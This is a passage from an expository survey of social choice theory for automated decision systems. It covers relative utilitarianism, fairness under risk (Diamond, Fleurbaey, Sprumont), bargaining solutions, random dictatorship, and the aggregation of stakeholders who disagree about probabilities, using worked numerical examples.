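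They weaken each condition using comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of others if every stakeholder can find a lottery over that set that is as good for her as the option. The lotteries may differ between stakeholders, whereas a redundant option requires one lottery that works for all of them. An option is therefore comparable if no stakeholder finds it better than her best option in the set or worse than her worst. B is comparable to A and C, because stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 are indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with a 90%, 80% and 50% chance respectively, and C otherwise. B isn't redundant, because the three chances differ. C is not comparable to A and B, because stakeholder 1 finds it worse than both.

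The weaker version of menu independence requires only that removing comparable options from the menu not change the ranking of the rest. Removing B must not affect how A ranks against C, but removing C may affect how A ranks against B. The weaker version of IIA requires the planner to ignore changes in preferences about options outside the menu if those options are comparable to the remaining ones both before and after the change. She must ignore where people place B between A and C if the menu is A and C, but she may take C into account if the menu is A and B.

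Each replacement leads to its own form of relative utilitarianism:

| | Keeps | Weakens | Sets 0 and 1 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu-contingent utilitarianism | IIA | Menu independence | The options on the menu, S |
| Setting-contingent utilitarianism | Menu independence | IIA | All possible options, X |

### How the two theorems work

Suppose that X also contains two options, P and Q. P is best for stakeholder 1 and worst for the other two, and Q is best for stakeholder 2 and worst for the other two. C is already best for stakeholder 3 and worst for the other two. Under the menu-contingent rule, the rescaled utilities are (1, 0, 0) for P, (0, 1, 0) for Q and (0, 0, 1) for C.

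Anonymity and neutrality force a tie on a menu of only P, Q and C, as they do when two people rank two options in opposite order. Peitler and Schlag derive neutrality for such menus rather than assuming it. They add a duplicate of each option that everyone finds as good as the original, remove the originals, and use IIA to change people's preferences about the removed options.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner ranks options by a weighted sum, so P, Q and C score w₁, w₂ and w₃. Since she is indifferent between the three, the weights are equal. If we add A and B to the menu, she remains indifferent between P, Q and C because A and B are comparable to all three, so the weights remain equal. If we then remove P and Q, the ranking of A, B and C does not change because P and Q are comparable to them, so equal weights still represent it. By IIA, this holds even if nobody ranks P and Q as we imagined.

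The proof needs spare options to serve as P and Q, so both theorems assume that X has at least 2n + 4 options for n stakeholders. With three stakeholders, X must have at least ten options, though most of them need not be on the menu. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, Peitler and Schlag construct other rules that satisfy the same axioms, because there are then profiles in which no option is comparable to the rest. For these profiles, such a rule can weight each person by the sum of her rescaled utilities, which gives more weight to people who like most of the options. Neither result covers the cases from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3 options. If A, B and C are the only possible options, a designer can still rescale and add utilities, but these axioms do not imply that she must.

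Every axiom is needed. Without anonymity, for example, the planner could give people any fixed positive weights. If she need not satisfy the vNM axioms, she can use the same scales but favour the worst-off person, a rule called relative egalitarianism. The weakened conditions must also cover more than redundant options. Peitler and Schlag show that they would otherwise allow a rule that gives people unequal weights according to how well they do under a particular compromise lottery.

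### Toys against a life

In Pearce's kindergarten example, option x gives four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and option y saves the fifth child's life. Peitler and Schlag add four options that are conceivable but not available. In each, one of the first four children dies and each of the others gets 1,001 toys.

For illustration, suppose that every child sets dying at 0 and living with 1,001 toys at 1. Let each of the first four value 1,000 toys at 0.999, and the fifth value being cured under y at 0.9. The two rules then score x and y as follows:

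| | Each of the four | Fifth child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, scaled over all six options | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| y, scaled over all six options | 0.999 | 0.9 | 4.896 |
| x, scaled over the menu | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| y, scaled over the menu | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The setting-contingent rule selects saving the child, but the menu-contingent rule selects letting him die, by 4 to 1, because it counts the loss of one toy as the largest loss each of the other children could suffer. On any menu of two options where nobody is indifferent, the menu-contingent rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

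A designer who applies the menu-contingent rule to one pair of options after another can therefore end up in the same cycles as pairwise majority. Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for policymakers, partly because policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions, and menu independence keeps these consistent. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where they think a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve together. The menu then includes only options that everyone finds at least as good as no agreement. They also suggest this rule where nobody knows the stakeholders' preferences beyond the menu, or where there is no natural limit to how good or bad the options could be.

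The kindergarten example is a strong case against rescaling over the menu when lives are at stake. It is weaker support for the setting-contingent rule, which gives the right answer only if someone lists the deaths of the other four children as options. If X contains only x and y, the two rules are identical. The axioms also don't single out either rule here, because five children would require at least fourteen options and the example has six.

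### Trivial and vital stakes

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. Eva will die without it, while Finn wants it for a mild rash. If the only possible options are to treat Eva or to treat Finn, each person has a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other, so both versions of the rule produce a tie. Asking them more questions about gambles over these two options cannot break the tie, because each gamble compares a person's best option only with that person's own worst.

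Adding an option in which Finn dies changes the result. If he would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to get rid of the rash, his utility for living with it is 0.9999. Treating Eva then scores 1.9999, and treating Finn scores 1. The setting-contingent rule can thus give vital stakes more weight than trivial ones if the list of options includes something as bad for Finn as death is for Eva.

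Peitler and Schlag's main economic example has no such common reference point. A monopolist sells a good to equal numbers of students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35; otherwise everyone pays $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total |
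|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

Total surplus is higher under a single price. The good costs nothing to produce, so prices can range from zero upwards, and at a price of zero the surplus would be $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. Dividing each group's surplus by these maximums gives both groups 0.25 under different prices. Under a single price, students fall to about 0.06 and adults rise to about 0.33, so the setting-contingent rule ranks different prices above a single price. If students made up less than about 29% of buyers, it would rank a single price higher.

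Peitler and Schlag defend the lower weight on each dollar of adults' surplus by arguing that adults could compensate students for the single price and still be better off, but in practice do not. This argument is persuasive if adults simply have more money, but the rule would reduce their weight in the same way if the good were a medicine that adults needed more than students did.

Karni and Weymark offer a more general defence. Their rule treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if this is false. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, someone who feels every gain and loss more intensely than her neighbours should not get more for that reason. This is a reasonable answer for differences in temperament, but it doesn't justify a tie between Eva and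 Finn. Even if they have the same capacity for well-being, they have very different amounts at stake in this decision.

### A comparison in disguise

Rescaling assumes that the difference between the worst and best options is equally large for everyone, which looks much like the comparison between people that the rule was supposed to avoid. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) distinguishes two readings of the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons. Baccelli rejects the narrow reading as false and accepts the broader one after some revision. Relative utilitarianism shows why both readings are tempting, since it needs no comparisons as input but its verdicts trade one person's gains against another's at a definite rate.

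Several defenders of the rule concede this. Marchant says that any rule in his family makes some comparisons, because it treats two people with the same preferences as gaining equally from the same change, although one might gain more. Karni and Weymark call their use of the 0–1 scale a normative judgement. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) holds that Harsanyi's theorem yields equal weights only if the scale of utility has a meaning of its own.

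The same paper proposes averaging people's choice probabilities instead of their utilities, which requires no common scale of utility. The planner's probability of choosing each option is a weighted average of the individual probabilities. If everyone in the running example always chooses her favourite and the weights are equal, the planner chooses A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. But all three stakeholders would rather have B for certain than this lottery, so a system that acted on the averaged choices would violate the Pareto principle for lotteries.

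Another reply is that the equal scales express equal standing, as votes do. A majority vote also gives the same weight to someone who barely cares and someone who cares a great deal, and few people think it measures welfare. Range voting, in which people choose their own scores between 0 and 1, is an even closer parallel, though it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Peitler and Schlag compare the setting-contingent rule to the majority principle. A utilitarian designer who accepts this reply can say that the system gave everyone an equal say, but not that it did the most good.

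### What the designer has to fix

Whoever lists the possible options can influence the result. Suppose someone adds to X in the running example an option D that will never be on the menu. Stakeholders 1 and 2 find D as bad as C, but stakeholder 3 likes it so much that C is only as good for her as a coin toss between D and A. Her rescaled utilities for A, B and C change from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 0.25 and 0.5. B's total drops to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.95, so A wins with 2. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding options can reverse the ranking of others in this way, as it can under the Borda count.

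Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice. They therefore object to an earlier rule of Yves Sprumont's, which takes the set of relevant outcomes as given, and recommend using only the menu or the full set X. This stops the planner from choosing a convenient list for each decision. But their theory also takes X as given, so a designer can still steer the results by deciding what X includes. The pricing example has a natural limit, because a price below cost makes no sense for the seller. Deciding which accidents belong on a vehicle's list is harder, and adding worse and worse ones makes ordinary differences count for less, by amounts that vary from person to person.

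A designer who wants to use relative utilitarianism therefore has several decisions to make before she sees anyone's preferences:

- She must choose between the menu and X, preferably by asking whether the system divides the benefits of an agreement or makes a series of policy decisions.
- If she chooses X, she must write down what it contains and why. Everyone needs a best and a worst option in it, which is not guaranteed if the list is infinite.
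- She must decide how much evidence of a preference is enough. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence, but if a fitted model mistakes noise in her answers for a preference, the rule stretches that preference to the full scale.
- She must decide what happens when the system gains new capabilities. Every new option may change the scales and reverse decisions between options that were already there, so she needs either to keep the old list or to check the old decisions again.

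If the stakeholders also disagree about the probabilities, she needs an extended version of the rule, such as the one in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020).

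## Fairness between stakeholders

Relative utilitarianism puts everyone on an equal scale, but like every weighted sum it ignores how utility is spread between people. Two people with 0.5 each count the same as one person with 1 and another with 0. Some critics object that a sum neglects people's chances before the outcome of a lottery is known, which economists call an ex ante concern. Others object that it neglects how unequal the outcomes are, which is an ex post concern. Addressing these two concerns can lead to different choices.

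### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Whoever gets the dose has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The total is 1 whoever gets the dose, so a planner who adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the dose to Ann. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

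The Pareto principle does not rank the two policies, since Ann prefers the certain dose and Bob prefers the toss. Diamond objects to the planner's independence axiom. An impartial planner finds "dose for Ann" and "dose for Bob" equally good, so by independence she can swap one for the other inside a lottery without changing its value. If she replaces "dose for Bob" on tails with "dose for Ann", the toss becomes a certain dose for Ann, so the two policies must be equally good.

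Mongin notes that Sen developed Diamond's objection in 1970, and Harsanyi answered both of them in 1975. He held that a rule of rationality that applies to individual decisions also applies to social ones. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, report that he also thought giving moral value to artificial randomisation would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but side with Diamond.

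Later critics pointed out that a planner who follows Diamond may never stop tossing the coin. Once it has landed in Ann's favour, the planner can again give her the dose or toss for it, and the reasoning that favoured the first toss seems to favour a second. Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should compare people's chances at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. Bob has had his chance, so the planner doesn't owe him another. Software can follow this advice only if it keeps a record of the draw, because a program that sees only the current list of patients will toss again each time it runs.

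Broome defends Harsanyi by counting fairness as part of the outcome. Going without the drug after losing a fair toss is different from going without it because nobody considered you. If being passed over lowers Bob's utility by 0.2, giving the dose to Ann yields (1, −0.2), for a total of 0.8, while the toss still yields a total of 1. The toss now has the higher total, and all the premises of Harsanyi's theorem still hold. Independence no longer implies that the two policies are equally good, because the toss is not a mixture of "Ann gets the dose outright" and "Bob gets the dose outright". However, the designer must now find out how much people care about procedures as well as results, and a planner could excuse almost any violation of independence by redescribing the outcomes.

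Epstein and Segal instead replace independence with two other axioms:

- **Mixture symmetry.** If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between mixing them one third to two thirds and mixing them two thirds to one third. Her indifference means that the competing claims balance, so preferring either mixture would reveal a bias.
- **Randomisation preference.** If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries but some people prefer the first and others the second, she strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one.

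Together with continuity and the strong Pareto principle, these axioms imply that the planner ranks options by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that favours balanced combinations. Under the function u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, for example, giving Ann the dose outright scores 1, giving her a one-third chance and Bob a two-thirds chance scores about 1.22, and tossing a fair coin scores 1.25.

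### Unequal outcomes for certain

A fair chance for everyone can still produce a very unequal result. Consider three prospects that depend on one coin toss, with utilities on a common scale:

| | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| One winner | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Even split | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 2 from every prospect, so Pareto indifference requires the planner to be indifferent between all three, as it did with the coin tosses over fruit. Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule gives the same answer because it depends only on expected utilities. But the prospect with one winner is certain to leave one person with a utility of 0 and the other with 4, so anyone who cares about equal outcomes will rank it below the other two.

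Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives an example about climate change. In one scenario, the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer; in the other, the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than it would have been without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, a planner who considers only expected utilities must call the change harmless, even though she knows she will judge the result catastrophic.

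Fleurbaey concludes that the Pareto principle is much less compelling for gambles than for final outcomes. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the gamble and an even split only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the winner would prefer the gamble and the loser would prefer the even split. The planner already knows that the gamble would give one of them a utility of 4 and the other 0, while the even split would give each 2. The only thing she doesn't know is who would win, which should not matter to an impartial planner. Someone who thinks the future is truly open could reply that, before the toss, there is no fact yet for Ann and Bob to be ignorant of. Fleurbaey answers that most practical risks come from ignorance of facts that already hold.

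The shared fate is different because the planner doesn't know whether everyone will win or lose. She has no better guide than Ann's and Bob's own attitudes to the risk. Fleurbaey looks for a rule that defers to people's attitudes when they all face the same risk, but that also takes inequality into account. For each possible result, the planner finds the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that result. She then takes the expected value of these levels.

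One version averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. Utilities of 4 and 0 have square roots of 2 and 0, which average 1, so this outcome is as good as 1 each, and the prospect with one winner scores 1. The even split scores 2, as does the shared fate, which is worth 4 on heads and 0 on tails.

The final squaring step keeps the planner from being more cautious than the people she acts for. Suppose Ann and Bob can have either a utility of 2 each for certain or a coin toss that gives them both 5 or both nothing. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 2.5. A planner who maximised the expected sum of square roots would reject the toss, which scores about 2.24 against 2.83 for the certain option, even though Ann and Bob end up equal either way. Under Fleurbaey's rule, she would choose the toss, which scores 2.5 against 2.

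Fleurbaey proves that a planner must use a rule of this form if she never prefers a prospect that is certain to turn out worse, respects unanimity about sure outcomes, and respects unanimity about risks that everyone shares equally. The plain average of utilities also has this form, so the axioms permit a concern for equality without requiring it. The planner still maximises an expected value, but if she cares about equality, she gives up Harsanyi's Pareto condition for lotteries with unequal results.

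### The utilities of the dead

The drawback of Fleurbaey's rule is that people whom a decision does not affect can change the verdict. Suppose Bob will have a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 2 for certain or a coin toss between 4 and 0. Only Ann's utility is at stake, and she is indifferent. But the toss gives Ann and Bob utilities of (4, 2) or (0, 2), which the square-root version of the rule values at about 2.91 and 0.5. The average is about 1.71, so the planner prefers the certain option, which is valued at 2. If Bob had 0 instead, the planner would be indifferent, like Ann.

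In practice, the people who face no risk are mostly those who have already died. A planner who applies this rule to everyone who ever lives must know how well off past generations were before she can decide about future risks. If she leaves out the dead, her ranking of the same prospects may change as people die, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality. Hospital software would face a smaller version of this problem, since whether it accepted a risky treatment for one patient could depend on how last year's patients had fared and how long the hospital kept their records.

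It would be natural to add an axiom that people with a guaranteed utility don't affect decisions about a risk that others share. Fleurbaey shows that, together with his condition about prospects that are certain to turn out worse, this brings back the weighted sum. Consider these prospects:

| | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's gamble | 4.05, 2 | 0.05, 2 |
| Certainty | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
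| Equal gamble | 2.95, 2.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |

The new axiom implies that Ann's gamble is better than certainty, because her expected utility is 2.05 and Bob is unaffected. Certainty is better than the equal gamble, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1.95, so Ann's gamble must also be better than the equal gamble. But a planner with even a moderate aversion to inequality prefers the equal gamble's result however the coin lands. She has to give up either her concern for equality or the idea that unaffected people don't matter. Fleurbaey's theorem is in one respect a stronger argument for Harsanyi's conclusion than the original, because it uses a version of the Pareto principle that is harder to reject.

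### Relative egalitarianism

In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) responds to Diamond with a rule that needs only people's preferences over lotteries. It scales each person's utility from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does, but compares lotteries by their lowest expected utility rather than the sum. If two lotteries tie, it compares the second lowest, and so on, a procedure known as leximin. The planner still obeys the strong Pareto principle but no longer satisfies the vNM axioms.

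Sprumont proves that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The strong Pareto principle and anonymity are familiar, and the others are:

- **Separability.** People who are indifferent between two lotteries do not affect how the planner ranks them.
- **Independence of inessential expansions.** Adding options doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones if nobody finds a new option better than her best or worse than her worst.
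- **Preference for compromise.** Suppose nobody is indifferent between a and b, and people disagree about which is better. If everyone finds c strictly better than the one she likes less, and no better than the other, then the planner ranks c at least as high as the lower-ranked of a and b.

Relative utilitarianism violates only the last of these axioms, which is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose option a gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and option b gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Under impartiality, a and b are equally good. If option c gives both people 0.11, it counts as a compromise, so the planner must rank it at least as high as a. She must therefore accept a loss of 0.79 for one person in return for a gain of 0.01 for the other. Sprumont acknowledges that the axiom recommends even the poorest compromises.

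Independence of inessential expansions fixes the utility scale. Without it, the planner could measure a person's utility from a lottery by the share of available lotteries that the person does not prefer to it, because no other axiom requires the planner to use vNM utility. Sprumont defends the axiom mainly as a practical convenience and sees no compelling ethical reason for it. He sets the scales using only options that are both feasible and ethically acceptable, so a designer who uses hard constraints to rule out actions has to apply them before rescaling.

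In the running example, options A, B and C have the utilities (1, 1, 0), (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). A coin toss between A and C gives everyone 0.5. B gives stakeholder 3 the same and the other two more, so the best lottery cannot include both A and C. A lottery over A and B never gives stakeholder 3 more than 0.5, so only mixtures of B and C can do better. If B has probability q, stakeholder 2 gets 0.8q and stakeholder 3 gets 1 − 0.5q. These are equal at q = 10/13, so the rule chooses B with probability 10/13 and C with probability 3/13. Stakeholders 2 and 3 then each have an expected utility of 8/13 ≈ 0.62, and stakeholder 1 has about 0.69.

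A vNM planner could never strictly prefer this lottery to both B and C. Stakeholder 3 gains from the lottery, since B for certain gives her only 0.5, so choosing it doesn't violate the Pareto principle. But it lowers the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off from 0.5 under B for certain to 10/13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38, because stakeholders 1 and 2 get 0 if the draw selects C. If we treat the three scales as comparable, the square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule therefore chooses B without a draw. A designer who wants to help the worst-off needs to say whether she means the person with the worst prospects or the person with the worst outcome.

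### Bargaining solutions

Relative egalitarianism comes from bargaining theory, which studies what people should agree on when each can insist on a default outcome. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they choose the lottery that maximizes the product of their gains over the default. According to Sprumont, Nash meant to describe the likely outcome of bargaining between rational agents, and later writers reinterpreted his solution as a fair way for a third party to arbitrate.

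The product can be used without comparing people's units of utility. Multiplying stakeholder 1's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking doesn't change. Suppose that failing to agree would be as bad for each stakeholder as her worst option. The products are then 0 for A, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 for B and 0 for C. No lottery does better than 0.36, because if a little probability moves from B to A or C, some stakeholders lose proportionally more than the rest gain. Nash's solution therefore chooses B for certain. For Ann and Bob's single dose, it chooses a fair coin toss, which has a product of ¼, while giving the dose to either of them for certain has a product of 0.

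Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975, for two people. It gives each person the same fraction of her largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Under their main axiom, nobody should end up worse off when new possibilities appear but nobody's minimum or maximum utility changes. This is reasonable when the new possibilities come from extra resources. As Sprumont explains, it makes no sense if they come from a change in people's preferences, yet the two cases cannot be distinguished in the classical theory, which uses only the available utilities.

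Giving everyone equal fractions can be wasteful when there are three people. In the running example, only a coin toss between A and C gives all three stakeholders the same utility, and everyone finds B at least as good as that coin toss. The economist Haruo Imai's extension to larger groups uses leximin instead. In this example, it gives the same lottery as relative egalitarianism, which chooses B with probability 10/13 and C with probability 3/13.

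Both solutions respect the Pareto principle, but Peitler and Schlag point out that neither always selects what a planner with vNM preferences would like best. Both also depend heavily on the default. If the system will do A unless everyone agrees otherwise, A is the only possible agreement, because every other lottery is worse for stakeholders 1 and 2. A designer who chooses a default for technical reasons may therefore decide the outcome without noticing.

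### Random dictatorship and averaged choices

A simpler way to give everyone a chance is to draw one stakeholder at random and do what she wants. This rule is called random dictatorship. If each stakeholder is equally likely to be drawn, it selects A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3 in the running example, the same lottery as averaging people's choice probabilities. The planner needs to know only each person's favourite option, and nobody can gain by naming a different one.

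*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, which proposes the averaging, treats the two rules as equivalent. The paper replaces Harsanyi's Pareto principle with one about how often people choose each option. For example, if everyone chooses x at least twice as often as y from a menu, the planner must too. Every other linear statement about choice probabilities that holds for everyone must also hold for the planner. She satisfies this condition exactly when her choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's, with the same weights on every menu.

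The paper offers several arguments for choosing at random. The rule gives both of Diamond's claimants a chance. When majorities form a cycle, the strongest preferences in a utility sum may nearly cancel. One person's favourite is then certain to win because of a tiny remaining difference, whereas a random draw gives each favourite a chance. The rule also protects against mistakes about how intense people's preferences are. If we set everyone's worst option at 0, each of n people has at least a 1/n chance of her best option, so the total expected utility is at least 1/n of the largest possible total, however each person's utility is scaled. Maximizing a sum that uses the wrong scales does not guarantee this.

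Despite these advantages, random dictatorship has drawbacks when there are more than two options. In the running example, all three stakeholders choose B with probability zero, so the paper's Pareto condition requires the planner never to choose it, even though all three would prefer B for certain to the draw. Random dictatorship therefore violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition for lotteries. The planner also no longer has a vNM ranking, because her choices don't follow from any single ranking. With only two options, the draw can never go against a unanimous preference, because whoever wins it will choose the option everyone prefers.

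| Rule | Choice in the running example | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule (sum plus products of pairs) | B | Planner's vNM axioms |
| Fleurbaey's rule (square-root version) | B | Pareto for lotteries |
| Relative egalitarianism | B 10/13, C 3/13 | Planner's vNM axioms |
| Nash | B | Planner's vNM axioms |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (Imai's extension) | B 10/13, C 3/13 | Planner's vNM axioms |
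| Random dictatorship, averaged choices | A 2/3, C 1/3 | Both |

### Whether an automated system should draw lots

The case for a random draw is strongest when claims are equal and the system cannot divide the good, as with Ann and Bob. Even a planner who adds up utilities has no reason to object, because the total is the same whoever wins and the toss does not reduce it. Hospital software that always broke ties by surname or patient number would favour the same people, for no reason the others could accept.

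Randomising is harder to justify when it means sometimes choosing a worse option. Under relative egalitarianism, the system chooses C in 3 cases out of 13 to improve stakeholder 3's prospects, although C is the worst option for the other two stakeholders. If the same people face the same decision every week, the system can alternate instead, choosing B in ten weeks out of every thirteen and C in the other three. Everyone then gets a share of good outcomes, which is more valuable than a chance of one. A patient who needs a kidney now cannot wait for her turn, so a fair procedure can offer her only a chance.

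Diamond's argument mostly doesn't apply to the autonomous vehicle, because the stakeholders are people who answered a survey. A draw among them gives each respondent's opinion a chance of deciding the outcome, but it doesn't give a fair chance to the passengers and pedestrians whose lives are at stake, since nearly all the respondents might want to sacrifice the same person. A designer who wants to treat the potential victims as equal claimants must randomise between them directly, and she needs a reason to do so when one action would kill two people and the other only one.

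Where a draw is appropriate, the system should make it once and store the result, so that an operator who dislikes the outcome can't run the program again. A hospital should hold its draw as soon as it knows who the claimants are, so that patients don't have to make plans before they know the result. People are in a similar position in military draft lotteries, which Epstein and Segal mention.

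## Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all stakeholders use the same probabilities. Everyone can agree on the odds of a fair draw, but people asked about the autonomous vehicle may disagree about how likely a swerve is to kill the passengers. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object that this assumption is too restrictive, because nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

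Economists describe such disputes with a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this theory, an option specifies an outcome for each possible state of the world, such as "the wall gives way" or "the wall holds", but doesn't fix the probabilities of those states. Each person has a utility function over outcomes and a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. She ranks options by their expected utility under her own belief.

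### The duel

Two men are deciding whether to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses and 0 if there is no duel. Each thinks he will win with probability 0.9, so each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from fighting. Both want the duel, so the Pareto principle requires the planner to want it too. But if she adds their utilities with equal weights, the duel has a total of 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel, so she prefers no duel whatever she believes about who would win.

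The example adapts one from Gilboa and his co-authors, and the conflict is general. Mongin proved in 1995 that it arises whenever the stakeholders and the planner all maximise expected utility in Savage's sense. As Brandl (2020) summarises the result in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, the Pareto principle requires the planner's preferences to match one stakeholder's, unless all stakeholders have the same belief or the same utility function. In 1998 Mongin extended the result to a framework that combines states with lotteries. He also covered utilities that depend on the state, provided that each person's preferences still reveal a unique belief.

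A bet shows why positive weights can conflict with unanimous preferences when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Ann bets one unit of utility on rain and Bob bets one unit against it, so each expects to gain 0.2. One person's gain is the other's loss, so the equally weighted sum of their utilities is 0 whether or not it rains. Now suppose placing the bet also lowers each person's utility by 0.1. Both still expect to gain 0.1, but the sum is −0.2 either way, so the planner rejects a bet that both of them want.

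Giving Ann twice Bob's weight doesn't help, because we can double Bob's stakes and repeat the argument. With suitable stakes, odds and fees, the argument works for any positive weights and any difference in beliefs. The planner can avoid the problem only by giving Ann or Bob no weight, and then she must also adopt the other's belief to satisfy the Pareto principle.

### Spurious unanimity

The two men disagree about who will win and about which of them should survive, but these disagreements cancel out and both favour fighting. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Each man wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than 5/6, so if either convinced the other of his own forecast, they would no longer agree to fight.

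Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of a state whose citizens all want to leave a union of states. Some want their state to be open to the world and believe independence will open it, while others want isolation and believe independence will isolate it. They would all vote to leave, although at least one group would be disappointed by the result.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. They credit a similar argument to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 considered a panel of experts. Every expert may prefer a to b even though b has the higher expected utility when calculated from their average utilities and average probabilities. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide in such cases.

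Peitler and Schlag divide the responses to Mongin's result into those that restrict the Pareto principle and those that allow the planner to depart from expected utility.

### Combining the beliefs

Gilboa and his co-authors apply the Pareto principle only to options whose possible outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. People who disagree about the chance of rain, for example, can still agree that a coin is fair. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be indifferent too. The two men disagree about the probabilities of the duel's outcomes, so their agreement doesn't bind the planner.

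This condition holds exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' functions (plus a constant), as in Harsanyi's theorem, and her belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs. The part about beliefs is unexpected, since the condition refers only to indifference. To prove it, suppose every stakeholder thinks an event is 50% likely, while the planner thinks it is 60% likely and prefers outcome x to outcome y. One option yields x if the event happens and y otherwise, and another yields the reverse. The stakeholders are all indifferent between these options, but the planner prefers the first, which violates the condition. She must therefore give the event a probability of 50% too. The rest of the proof extends this to other events and shows that her probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Further conditions make the weights positive, so her probabilities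 are a weighted average of theirs.

This is a single-profile result, and the weights can change from one profile to another. Brandl adds that the result may not restrict the planner's utility function at all. If there are at least as many stakeholders as outcomes, almost any utility function can be written as a weighted sum of theirs.

Brandl's own rule is multi-profile. It averages the stakeholders' beliefs with equal weights, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does, and adds up the results. In the duel example, losing becomes 0, winning becomes 1 and no duel becomes 5/6. The total is 1 whoever wins and about 1.67 without a duel, so the rule ranks no duel above the duel.

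The rule's weights follow mainly from two of its six axioms. The first applies when a stakeholder who was indifferent between all options forms preferences. If the planner was indifferent between two options, and her belief and the stakeholder's new belief agree on the probabilities of each option's possible outcomes, she must side with the stakeholder. Together with continuity and two weaker conditions, this axiom makes each person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. The second axiom, a version of Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options, makes the weights constant. Anonymity then makes them equal. The theorem assumes at least three stakeholders and four outcomes, so a designer can apply the rule to the duel but cannot say that the axioms require it there.

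Averaging works less well when people disagree because they have different information. Brandl describes a race between three horses that at first seem equally likely to win. One bet pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and another pays if horse 3 wins. One bettor learns privately that horse 1 cannot run, and another learns privately that horse 2 cannot. Each now gives horse 3 a 50% chance and is indifferent between the bets, so the restricted Pareto condition makes the planner indifferent too. Yet their combined information shows that horse 3 is certain to win. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation*. It disappears if the bettors tell each other what they know, which is a reason for a system to collect people's evidence as well as their probabilities.

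Dietrich's rule handles the race correctly by multiplying beliefs. With two people of equal weight, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Horses 1 and 2 each have a probability of zero for one of the bettors, so the rule gives horse 3 a probability of 1.

His main argument for multiplying is about new information. In his version of the duel, the first man may be stronger, the second man may be stronger, or the second man may have a better weapon. The first man wins only if he is stronger. Everyone then learns that the weapons are equally good.

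| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief, before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief, before | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average, before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| First man's belief, after | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Second man's belief, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average, after | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |

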